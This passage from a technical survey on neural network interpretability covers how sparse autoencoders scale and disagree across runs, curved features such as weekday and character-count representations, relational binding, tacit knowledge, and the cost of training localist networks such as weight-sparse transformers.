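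The reducible part of this error halves only when the dictionary becomes about nine times as large, as one would expect if many rare concepts were still missing. The constant 18.6% is an extrapolation, and nobody has proved that it is a real floor. If it is, even an infinite dictionary would leave that much error, so the floor would be evidence against single directions as the unit of description and would not suggest that the dictionary must be exponentially large. Curved features and activity that is not sparse could cause such a floor.

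The part that a dictionary fails to capture matters for explaining a model's behaviour. Researchers used a dictionary of 10 million latents to trace how the input influences the output in an 18-layer model. About 39% of the influence, weighted by strength, ran through error terms, which the latents do not explain.

Dictionary size is a poor estimate of how many features a network has, because the researcher chooses the size. Gemma Scope warns that 30 million latents would not show that there are 30 million features. A newer method, which splits a network's weights rather than its activations into simple components, gives a more stable count. When researchers varied the number of components available in a small language model from half to four times the standard number, between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed in use each time. In the transcoders they trained for comparison, the number of live latents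 rose with dictionary size.

### Agreement between training runs

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn different latents. If a dictionary lists what is in the network, they should find the same ones. How much two SAEs disagree depends on what one compares. Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs with 3,072 latents each, and 94% of the directions in one had a close counterpart in the other.

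Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, also compared which latents were active. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and allowed 40 to be active at a time. When they matched the latents of two runs as closely as possible, the matched pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. But the sets of active latents had an average overlap of only 0.40 (the number in both sets divided by the number in either), which corresponds to about 23 shared latents out of 40. So two dictionaries with similar directions can still describe the same input differently.

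Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the two dictionaries are identical. They also prove that two runs must nearly agree under certain conditions:

- both reconstruct the activations with little error;
- the directions that fire on any two inputs are close to perpendicular to one another;
- the latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

Three changes to the SAE bring it closer to these conditions. The first lets activations be negative, so one latent can cover a direction and its opposite. On Pythia, this change alone raised the overlap to 0.63, or about 31 of 40. The second penalises overlap between directions that fire together, and the third gives the encoder several steps instead of one. On artificial data, all three changes together raised the overlap from 0.11 to 0.997. On Pythia, the full version had the lowest error but an overlap of only 0.38, no better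 than the ordinary SAE. The theorem shows that agreement is possible in principle, but current training doesn't reach it on real activations.

Artificial data also let researchers check a dictionary against the correct answer. Korznikov and colleagues created activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the TopK version recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, the TopK version recovered 99.9% and at least two of the others recovered almost none. This test is harsher than most real cases, since 20 active concepts in 100 dimensions is very crowded, but it shows that low error doesn't guarantee the right dictionary.

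The SAEs recovered almost only the most common directions, as Peng and colleagues' theory predicts. Frequency probably also explains much of the disagreement between runs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports an experiment in which the latents that reappeared from run to run carried most of the useful information, while the unstable ones were mostly rare and responded to superficial features of the text. A researcher can therefore trust the common entries of a dictionary more than the rare ones, but the concepts that matter for safety may be among the rare ones.

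### New combinations

A compositional code is valuable because it can represent combinations that never occurred in training. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs keep this advantage, using artificial activations that contained known concepts in superposition and leaving certain combinations out of the training data. In the simplest version, concept 1 always appears with concept 2 during training and with concept 3 in the test. An SAE can do well in training with a latent that mixes concepts 1 and 2, but that latent is misleading in the test.

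SAEs failed this test at every size from 50 to 10,000 concepts, and their latents predicted whether a concept was strongly active no better than the raw activations did. More training data did not help.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then replaced the encoder with per-input sparse coding, which, like basis pursuit, searches afresh for a small set of active directions that explains each input. With the true directions, sparse coding predicted the concept correctly in about 97% of new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. The activations therefore contained the necessary information. With the directions that the SAEs had learned, it did hardly better than the SAEs' own encoders, so the main fault was in the learned dictionary.

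An older way to learn a dictionary alternates between sparse coding and small corrections to the directions. It worked well with up to 500 concepts, reaching 92% accuracy on new combinations compared with 83% for a linear probe. It failed too with 5,000 concepts, where the learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. Sparse coding therefore works on small problems, but nobody has yet shown that it works for new combinations at the scale of a language model.

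On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, the same method averaged 95.8% accuracy across eight text-classification tasks with a dictionary of 16,384 latents, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a probe on the raw activations. These tasks don't test new combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in ordinary language, so it remains unclear how badly SAEs fail on such combinations.

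### Human judges and random directions

A dictionary with gaps may still be easier to understand than the neurons it replaces. Colin and colleagues tested this in *Local vs distributed representations* with ResNet50, an image classifier. For each of 80 neurons, they took the 300 images that activated it most, used matrix factorisation to find a few directions that account for the activations, and picked the most prominent one. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that barely did, then decided which of two further images belonged with the first group.

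The 393 participants who passed the attention checks gave 15,720 answers. They were more accurate for directions than for neurons in all three experiments, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers. In one experiment, the two groups of images came from similar categories, which made the task harder because participants couldn't succeed just by noticing that only one group contained, say, monkeys. In all but one part of the network, setting a direction's activation to zero also lowered the classifier's output score more than setting a neuron's activation to zero, which suggests that the network relies on the directions.

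The study supports the general idea that directions are better units than neurons. It provides less evidence about SAEs, because its directions came from a simpler method that analysed one neuron's images at a time. As Colin and colleagues acknowledge, the task measures only whether images look alike, and people can sort images correctly without understanding what the network responds to.

People can also find patterns in directions chosen at random. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators looked for a common theme in the sentences that most activated a neuron or a random direction. They found one for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of randomly chosen groups of sentences. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a role in the network.

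Korznikov and colleagues found the same problem in the standard scores for SAEs. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while keeping parts of them random. In one version the decoder's directions could not change at all. In another they could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A third version had a random encoder. The best of these came very close to fully trained SAEs:

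| Test | Partly random SAE | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting from a description which texts activate a latent | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Recognising a concept from a single latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Even with the limit of 0.8, a "near-random" latent can contain a great deal of what the SAE has learned. For example, a direction that combines 0.8 of its random start with 0.6 of a real feature satisfies the limit, and its overlap with the feature is 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02.

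When the directions could not change at all, the SAE explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and its score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. Its score for recognising concepts from a single latent was 0.70, the same as the trained SAE's. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, so a larger dictionary can raise this score without containing better features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests and not of SAEs in general.

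Tests with known answers separate trained and random dictionaries more clearly. Researchers trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned to predict chess moves, and checked whether the latents revealed which piece stood on which square. The best SAEs scored 0.85 out of 1. SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights scored 0.01, so the latents picked up something the model had learned. Linear probes, which are trained on the correct answers, scored 0.98.

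## Representations that single directions do not capture

Every entry in a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) dictionary is a single direction. If a network represents something in another way, even a longer dictionary will describe it clumsily or miss it. Researchers have found that networks represent some quantities along curves instead of single directions. They have also argued that networks may encode relations and rules in ways that a list of directions would not show.

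### Features with more than one dimension

A feature that takes up two dimensions may just be two one-dimensional features. To identify such cases, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups that either vary independently or are never active together. Single directions are enough to represent both kinds of reducible feature, such as latitude and longitude, which vary independently, and breeds of dog, which never occur together.

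A circle can't be split into two independent coordinates, or into two coordinates that are never both non-zero. Suppose points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. If a point's horizontal coordinate is 1, its vertical coordinate must be 0, and if the horizontal coordinate is 0, the vertical one must be 1 or −1. The coordinates therefore depend on each other, and rotating the circle doesn't change that. Both coordinates are also non-zero at almost every point, so they don't exclude each other.

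Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. They also found circles for days and months in the open language model Mistral 7B.

Engels and colleagues then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. To test whether the models used the circles, they moved the starting day's activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. So the circle carries the information that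 the models use about the day.

The circle alone doesn't show that the model adds days by moving around it. GPT-2 has the same circles but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right. Engels and colleagues also found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

### Weekdays as seven points

The activations for the seven days of the week may lie on a circle even if the points between them have no meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" on a given day shifted the activation towards the previous day and "very late" shifted it towards the next, which suggests a continuous representation of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this interpretation in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found little support for it.

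In Llama-3.1-8B, researchers fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days of the week in an early layer, then moved an activation around it at constant speed. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. When they repeated this close to the output, the model's output changed more smoothly, as earlier researchers had reported.

They also looked for inputs that would land between two days:

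- Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.
- Uncertainty between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the activation towards the centre of the ring but kept it in line with one of the two days.
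- In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. Without that shared shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

The evidence from clock times and uncertainty is the most convincing, because it tests specific things that the gaps might represent. The step-like response is weaker evidence, since Gupta and colleagues found that the model's scores for the weekday names account for much of it. Weekdays are also discrete, so a ring for colour or temperature might behave differently.

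If the weekday feature consists of seven points, a dictionary with seven latents can represent each day with its own latent. But no single latent would show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. A researcher has to look at all seven latents' directions together to see that.

### Counting characters

A character count can take many more values than a day of the week. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit.

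Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. Such a probe succeeds whenever some combination of coordinates rises steadily with the count, whatever the curve does in other directions, so a high R² does not show that the quantity lies along one direction.

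If the model spaced 150 counts evenly along a single direction, either neighbouring counts would be too close to distinguish or the largest count would need a very large activation. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would solve that problem but take up 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without very large activations.

The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width, which the model represents on a similar curve. Some attention heads, which move information between tokens, rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, making the match strongest just before the line is full. If the count and width each varied along a single direction, a linear map could only stretch and shift them, so it couldn't produce a match that peaks at a particular distance.

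Two interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace made the model worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions. Replacing the activation for one count with the average activation for another changed whether the model broke the line.

A dictionary of 10 million latents contained ten for the character count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. Two or three were active at a time, and together they reproduced the curve closely. But the dictionary turns one rotation into many separate connections between "count" latents and "width" latents. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work this creates for the researcher a "complexity tax".

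### What it costs to cover a surface

Ten latents are enough to cover the character count because it is represented along a curve, which is one-dimensional. Covering a higher-dimensional surface in the same way would take many more latents.

Suppose a feature can be any point on a circle of radius 1, and only one latent may be active at a time. A latent can scale its direction but not rotate it, so the smallest possible error is the sine of the angle between the point and the nearest latent's direction. Keeping the error below 0.1 requires a direction within 5.7 degrees of every point, which takes 32 latents. On the surface of a sphere of radius 1, each latent covers a small round patch, and covering the whole surface takes at least 399 latents. In general, if the permitted error is e and the surface has D dimensions, each patch extends about e in each dimension, so the number of latents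 needed grows like (1/e)ᴰ.

| Surface | D | Latents if one is active at a time | Latents as coordinate axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 32 | 4 |
| Surface of a ball | 2 | at least 399 | 6 |
| The same in four-dimensional space | 3 | at least 4,700 | 8 |
| The same in five-dimensional space | 4 | at least 53,000 | 10 |

This kind of covering, called tiling, is a one-hot code for positions on the surface, and the number of latents it needs grows exponentially with the surface's dimension. The last column shows an alternative that uses two latents for each axis of the space, one for each end, because an ordinary latent can't have a negative activation. With these, an SAE can reproduce every point exactly by using several latents at once.

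The sparsity penalty favours tiling because the activations of the four axis latents on the circle add up to 1.27 on average, while a single well-placed tile needs an activation of only about 1. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on artificial surfaces. On a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as the SAE added dozens of latents. On some higher-dimensional spheres, it was still falling at 10,000 latents.

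If an SAE uses many latents to cover one surface, it could fail to find other features. Michaud and colleagues model an SAE as assigning a limited number of latents wherever they reduce the loss most. They assume that the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n latents reduce the loss on one surface to n^−β. In the model they adapt, β is inversely proportional to the surface's dimension D, so adding latents reduces the loss slowly on high-dimensional surfaces. If β is smaller than α, the SAE assigns most of its latents to common surfaces and none to rare features. In one simulation with a single surface and many ordinary features, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

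Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. In several public SAEs, a latent's frequency was roughly proportional to its rank raised to a power between −0.57 and −0.74. They took this to mean that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is −(1 + α), so these values would make α negative, which their model doesn't allow.

Their best evidence against the problem comes from a more realistic test, in which the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in direction. The SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension, the number needed for coordinate axes. Engels and colleagues saw similar variation in distance in GPT-2, where the circles grew and shrank with the strength of the feature.

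Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, report that SAEs trained on language models seem to mix latents that each cover a patch of a surface with latents that act like axes, a pattern they call dilution. On artificial data with known surfaces, SAEs recovered the surfaces best with about four latents active at a time. With fewer, they split the surface into fragments, and with more, many redundant latents fired for each point.

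Dilution may explain some SAE failures. Two training runs can tile the same surface in different but valid ways, which would make their dictionaries differ. Steering with one tile can also push an activation off the surface into a region that the model does not normally use.

The exponential parameter gap does not look large in practice for the known examples. Representations of weekdays and character counts lie on curves, and Bhalla and colleagues describe colours as lying on a curved surface with dimensions for hue and lightness. The gap would become severe if networks had many features that need five or more dimensions and can't be split into simpler ones, but researchers have not found such features.

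### Relations between features

A dictionary can list the things in a scene without recording how they are related. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a network that only adds together a vector for each animal, so that a duck sitting on a capybara has the same representation as a capybara sitting on a duck. Thorpe's compositional code has a similar problem with a red circle and a blue square.

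A network could solve this by transforming one of the vectors before adding it. If x describes the animal on top and y the animal underneath, the network could store x + Ay, where A is a fixed matrix that maps y's directions to different ones. "Duck" then has one direction for the top position and another for the bottom. An SAE trained on such sums would probably learn a separate latent for each. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features. Binding can therefore make the dictionary seem to contain two concepts when there is one concept in two roles.

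The number of echoes depends on how the network binds concepts together. With 10,000 concepts, two roles give 20,000 directions, one for each concept in each role. A network could also represent a tree, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence, by applying one matrix for each left branch and another for each right branch. A tree with five levels of branching has 32 end points, and each concept has a direction at each end point, which gives 320,000 directions. Another scheme multiplies every entry of x by every entry of y and compresses the result. This gives each pair of concepts its own direction, for a total of 100 million.

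That last scheme can also hide features. An SAE might learn "inspiring" and "architecture" separately but see too few examples of "inspiring architecture" to learn the direction for the pair. In an early SAE, researchers found separate latents for prepositions in scientific text and in discussions of poetry, but none for prepositions in general. We would expect this pattern if the network multiplied features together, though ordinary feature splitting could also produce it.

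Some relations may not correspond to any direction. Wattenberg and Viégas describe evidence from Feng and Steinhardt that language models link related words by giving them matching identifiers. Each identifier is a part of the word's activation that is close to the same part of the other word's activation, and the model uses this match to link the two. The identifiers could be almost random and differ from text to text. An SAE applied to one token at a time would extract nothing meaningful from them, because the information is in the comparison between two tokens.

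Echoes could also explain why the best direction for detecting a behaviour is sometimes a poor direction for changing it. Suppose one direction marks that the current word is toxic, and its echo marks that the previous word was toxic. A probe can use whatever combination of the two best detects toxic text. But the model's next word may depend much more on one than the other, so steering may need a different combination.

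Wattenberg and Viégas describe these arguments as conjectural. The additive scheme is the most plausible for transformers, because attention heads add transformed information from other tokens. There is less evidence for multiplication, and one study of an image model found little sign of it. The echo hypothesis is testable. If a single matrix maps many latents onto their supposed duplicates, the duplicates are probably echoes. A researcher could then shorten the description considerably by listing only the original latents and the matrix.

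### Knowledge that no direction represents

A deeper objection is that a network can know something without representing it anywhere. The essay that named the monosemanticity assumption develops this objection against what it calls the strong feature hypothesis, which combines three claims:

1. Every variable in the network's computation is a direction in activation space.
2. A layer can hold more of these directions than it has dimensions.
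3. Each direction stands for something that a person can understand in isolation.

If all three were true, a long enough list of directions would describe the network completely. Researchers could then go through the list looking for dangerous features, a strategy known as enumerative safety.

The author accepts that networks use superposition and represent many things as directions, but doubts that every variable can be understood in isolation. For example, a network might keep a count of how many times it has repeated a step. The counter could lie along a single direction, but a researcher couldn't understand it by looking at the inputs that activate it, because its meaning comes from the procedure that uses it.

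The argument against "every variable" comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose a network can move a knight correctly in chess only because it explicitly represents the rule. Some other part of the network must apply that representation. If this part also needed an explicit representation of how to apply the rule, something else would have to apply that one, and so on without end. Eventually, some part of the network must behave correctly without an explicit representation of how to do so. Dennett calls this kind of knowledge tacit.

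The essay's clearest example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. It may prefer one chess move to another because it searched many later positions and found that the first move led to better results. The preference appears somewhere in the program, but no single variable contains the reason for it. Goals might work the same way. Animals behave as if they were trying to maximise their number of descendants, but mostly through many separate behaviours, without representing that goal. A list of features might therefore omit a goal that a model effectively pursues.

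The regress argument shows that some knowledge must be tacit, but not how much. A supporter of dictionaries can reply that the weights contain the rules and the directions contain the variables the rules act on. The list would then be incomplete but could still include everything a safety researcher wants to monitor. AlphaZero is also a favourable example for the essay, since its search is a separate program outside the network. The author would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model.

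One reader of the essay thought that existing techniques can't yet distinguish a network without the right directions from a network whose directions people can't understand. The same reader reported that many concepts respond poorly to steering along a direction, and took this as weak evidence against the hypothesis. Another reader asked whether any experiment could distinguish the two cases even in principle. The author answered that a mechanism with a clear function but no good description in terms of directions would count against the hypothesis, and gave the circles as an example.

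A third reader offered a reason to expect directions in some cases. A network that combines concepts freely needs to keep them in separate subspaces, and a network that makes a yes-or-no decision about a concept needs a direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. A direction is therefore the natural result when a network does both, but a larger subspace would do if it only combines concepts. This fits the examples above. The model represents the character count as a curve and produces a simple yes-or-no boundary only at the end, when it decides whether to break the line.

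In a later review, the author wrote that the title should have said the hypothesis is wrong. The author now thinks the regress was probably always fatal to any version that includes the third claim. The author finds it more defensible, though still doubtful, that networks compute mostly with directions, whether or not people can interpret them. The author still considers SAEs useful for exploration, but not for finding a model's true variables.

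### Regions of activation space

Several methods use units of analysis other than directions, and each has its own counting problem. The polytope lens, which Engels and colleagues credit to Black and colleagues (2022), describes a network in terms of the linear regions that the network divides its input space into. We can rely on a direction to have a consistent meaning only where there are few boundaries between regions.

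Even small trained networks have thousands of regions in a single plane, too many to interpret one by one, so researchers have to group them. The usefulness of the method then depends on how they do this. The sensitivity map by Gupta and colleagues suggests one way, because it has seven areas, one for each day of the week, in which small changes have little effect on later layers.

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) model activations as a mixture of 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 overlapping regions. Each region is a cloud of points with a centre and ten directions in which the points can vary. They describe an activation mostly by the centre of its cloud and its position within that cloud.

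This is a mixture model with some compositional structure inside each component, so it avoids only part of the exponential growth in parameters. Suppose activations had thirty independent yes-or-no attributes. Ten directions within each cloud could represent ten of them, but covering every combination of the other twenty would require about a million clouds. With 32,000 clouds on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, the mixture model already has about 811 million parameters, roughly a third as many as Gemma.

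It nevertheless did well in tests, including a benchmark that measures whether a method can find and change a specific piece of information, such as the continent a city is in, without affecting other information.

| Accuracy on Gemma-2-2B | SAE | Mixture of regions | Best supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
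| Position of a multiple-choice answer | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |

The centres alone were enough for the three geographical tasks. On the multiple-choice task, using only the centres reduced accuracy from 80% to 39%, so the variation within clouds matters for that task. Moving activations towards a centre steered the models better than SAE latents did in most settings, although prompting worked better still.

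More clouds did not consistently improve steering. Shafran and colleagues suggest that a larger mixture mainly splits broad concepts into narrower ones. In a sample of 670 clouds, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. For example, separate clouds for happiness and surprise belonged to a wider group of emotion clouds. A researcher who wants the concept of emotion still has to combine these clouds, as with SAE features that each cover part of a concept.

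### Subspaces and weights

Subspace methods treat groups of dimensions as units. If the subspaces are at right angles, their number can't grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer with 2,304 dimensions has room for at most 72 subspaces of 32 dimensions each at right angles. A network could fit many more if they overlapped slightly, as it can with single directions. When researchers split a layer into subspaces without using labels, only some of the subspaces had a clear role.

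Another approach builds subspaces from an existing dictionary. Engels and colleagues grouped latents that point in similar directions. This works for latents that tile a curve, because they lie close together, but it misses latents that serve as coordinate axes, because those are at right angles to each other. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped latents by whether they tend to fire together or tend not to. On artificial data, this method recovered the original surfaces without any labels. It also found known surfaces in a language model, but Bhalla and colleagues consider it unreliable when a latent takes part in several features.

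Parameter decomposition applies the same idea to the weights. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* treats it as a separate family of methods because it divides up the network's computation instead of its activations. Parameter decomposition is therefore the most natural method for finding tacit knowledge, since a rule such as how a knight moves could be a component of the weights even if no activation represents it. The number of components in use is more stable than the size of an SAE's dictionary, but this does not show that each component is a rule. Researchers would have to change one component at a time and check that only the matching behaviour changes.

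## What it costs to train a network with one concept per unit

Sparse autoencoders and their alternatives describe a network after training. Training a network whose units are localist features tests the parameter argument more directly, because it shows how much larger the network must be to perform as well as an ordinary one. In the parity-block example, giving each unit one meaning about doubled the number of parameters, while a one-hot code multiplied it by 230 million. For language models, the measured overhead ranges from almost nothing to a factor of 1,000, largely because researchers count different things.

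### Activation functions

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Most attempts to build localist units concern the feed-forward neurons. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) changed these neurons' activation function so that active neurons suppress one another. The function raises e to the power of each neuron's input, divides the result by the sum of these powers across the layer, and multiplies the input by that fraction. Inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. A single 4 among zeros passes through almost unchanged, but four inputs of 1 shrink to a quarter each. The function therefore greatly weakens a concept spread over many neurons but barely changes one that has its own neuron.

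In preliminary experiments, models with this function performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a step that rescales the layer's outputs. With this step, models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary ones of nearly the same size. In a blind test on models with up to 40 layers, evaluators found a plausible meaning for about 60% of the neurons in the new models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones.

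The rescaling probably restored performance by allowing superposition again, because it amplifies the faint patterns that the activation function had suppressed. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", but after rescaling, many of its weaker activations had nothing to do with either word. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in the test because the evaluators had looked only at strong activations. The drop in performance without rescaling is therefore the better guide to how much performance a network loses when each unit represents one concept.

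*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) found that very small networks can have more neurons that stand for a single concept without increasing their loss. The networks had several solutions with the same loss, and some of these had more single-concept neurons. Those solutions had moderately negative biases, which keep a neuron off unless its input is strong. Adding neurons to each layer also helped, but took more computing power. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites mixed evidence from larger models. In one study, performance improved when neurons became less specialised, while another found the opposite relationship.

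### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections between units instead. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The share they kept fell gradually during training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily read a concept spread over many units. All the models were trained to predict Python code, and most had eight layers.

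To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm froze as many units as it could at their average activation while keeping the error below a set level. The remaining units and their connections form the circuit for the task. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

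With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger without adding non-zero weights improved both. A sparse model can therefore regain performance through size, but Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

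Much of this overhead comes from the zeros. If one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, a processor that multiplies whole matrices does 1,000 multiplications for each one that involves a non-zero weight. Software can skip the zeros, but then it can't use the parts of the chip designed for dense matrices. On an Nvidia H100, those parts perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues argue that even specially designed hardware would be slower with sparse matrices than with dense ones, because it would need extra wiring to route each weight separately.

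The number of non-zero weights is closer to the quantity in the theorem about mixtures. The positions of those weights also carry information, but when one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, recording a position takes only about 11 bits, less than the 16 bits used for the weight. The factor of 100 to 1,000 therefore mostly reflects extra computation and is weak evidence of how many parameters a localist network needs.

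Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as an obstacle in November 2026. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce frontier models. They suggest building interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, or training a sparse model alongside a dense one with learned translations between their activations. In an early test of the second idea, they changed the sparse model's unit for quotation mark type and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to produce the other type of mark.

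### Whether the small circuits are real

A small circuit is good evidence only if the full model uses it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks and a less consistent advantage on the third. But the pruning algorithm also found a circuit for the nonsense task of continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for choosing between "he" and "she".

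In another task, the correct pronoun referred to the first of two people. Drori pruned a model using only sentences where the two people had different genders. On sentences where they had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong. These circuits apparently used a shortcut that the full model didn't rely on, such as choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Drori concludes that the flaw is in the pruning method, not in sparse training. Drori also set removed units to zero instead of to their average, which gives smaller and possibly less faithful circuits. The 16-fold reduction is therefore uncertain, but the basic finding that sparse models have simpler circuits mostly held up.

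Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used no pruning in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). They removed one weight at a time, recorded which predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as when the current word is "import" or "from". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to hold up on ten new samples of text.

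By this test, 15% of the non-zero weights were interpretable in the model from Gao and colleagues, and 9.6% in a sparse model from Drori. The rate was 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's and 0.4% in Pythia-70M, an ordinary small language model. Among the sparse models' most influential weights, about a quarter were interpretable. These rates are probably underestimates, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens. Even so, most of the remaining weights have no short explanation yet, so the extra computing power has not produced a fully localist network.

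### More neurons, fewer of them active

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) made the most direct measurement of how many extra units a network needs to have one concept per unit, in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained 35 five-layer models on short children's stories, with 256 to 16,384 feed-forward neurons per layer. Most of the models limited how many neurons in a layer could fire for each token, allowing only the most active 8, 16, 32 or 64. A language model described what activated a neuron, and the neuron's score measured how well that description predicted which of 20 new texts would activate it. Guessing would score 0.5.

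| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | none | 0.565 |
| Dense | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Dense | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The sparse model had about the same loss as the dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer. Its neurons were much more interpretable, but it needed eight times as many of them, which raised the number of feed-forward weights from 2.6 million to about 21 million. Width alone explains little of the improvement in interpretability, since the dense model as wide as the sparse one scored only 0.667. The sparse model has a compositional code, because eight neurons are active at once in each layer.

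Korznikov and colleagues also fitted a formula to all 35 models, in which the loss is proportional to M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015), where M is the width of the layer and K is the number of active neurons. Keeping the loss constant while reducing K from 64 to 8 requires 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3, times the width. The required width follows a power law in K with a small exponent, so it grows slowly as the code becomes sparser.

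The estimate is rough because loss depends so weakly on width that a 1% error in loss corresponds to an error of about 30% in width. Extra neurons may also go unused. In the widest models with eight active neurons, 23% of neurons almost never fired.

When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons.

### Routed expert layers

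Many of today's largest language models already have very wide feed-forward layers of which only a small part is active at a time. Engineers call them mixture-of-experts layers, but they are not mixtures in the statistical sense. Each expert is a small feed-forward network, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the output for an input x as

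y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N·E_N(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for every expert it doesn't choose.

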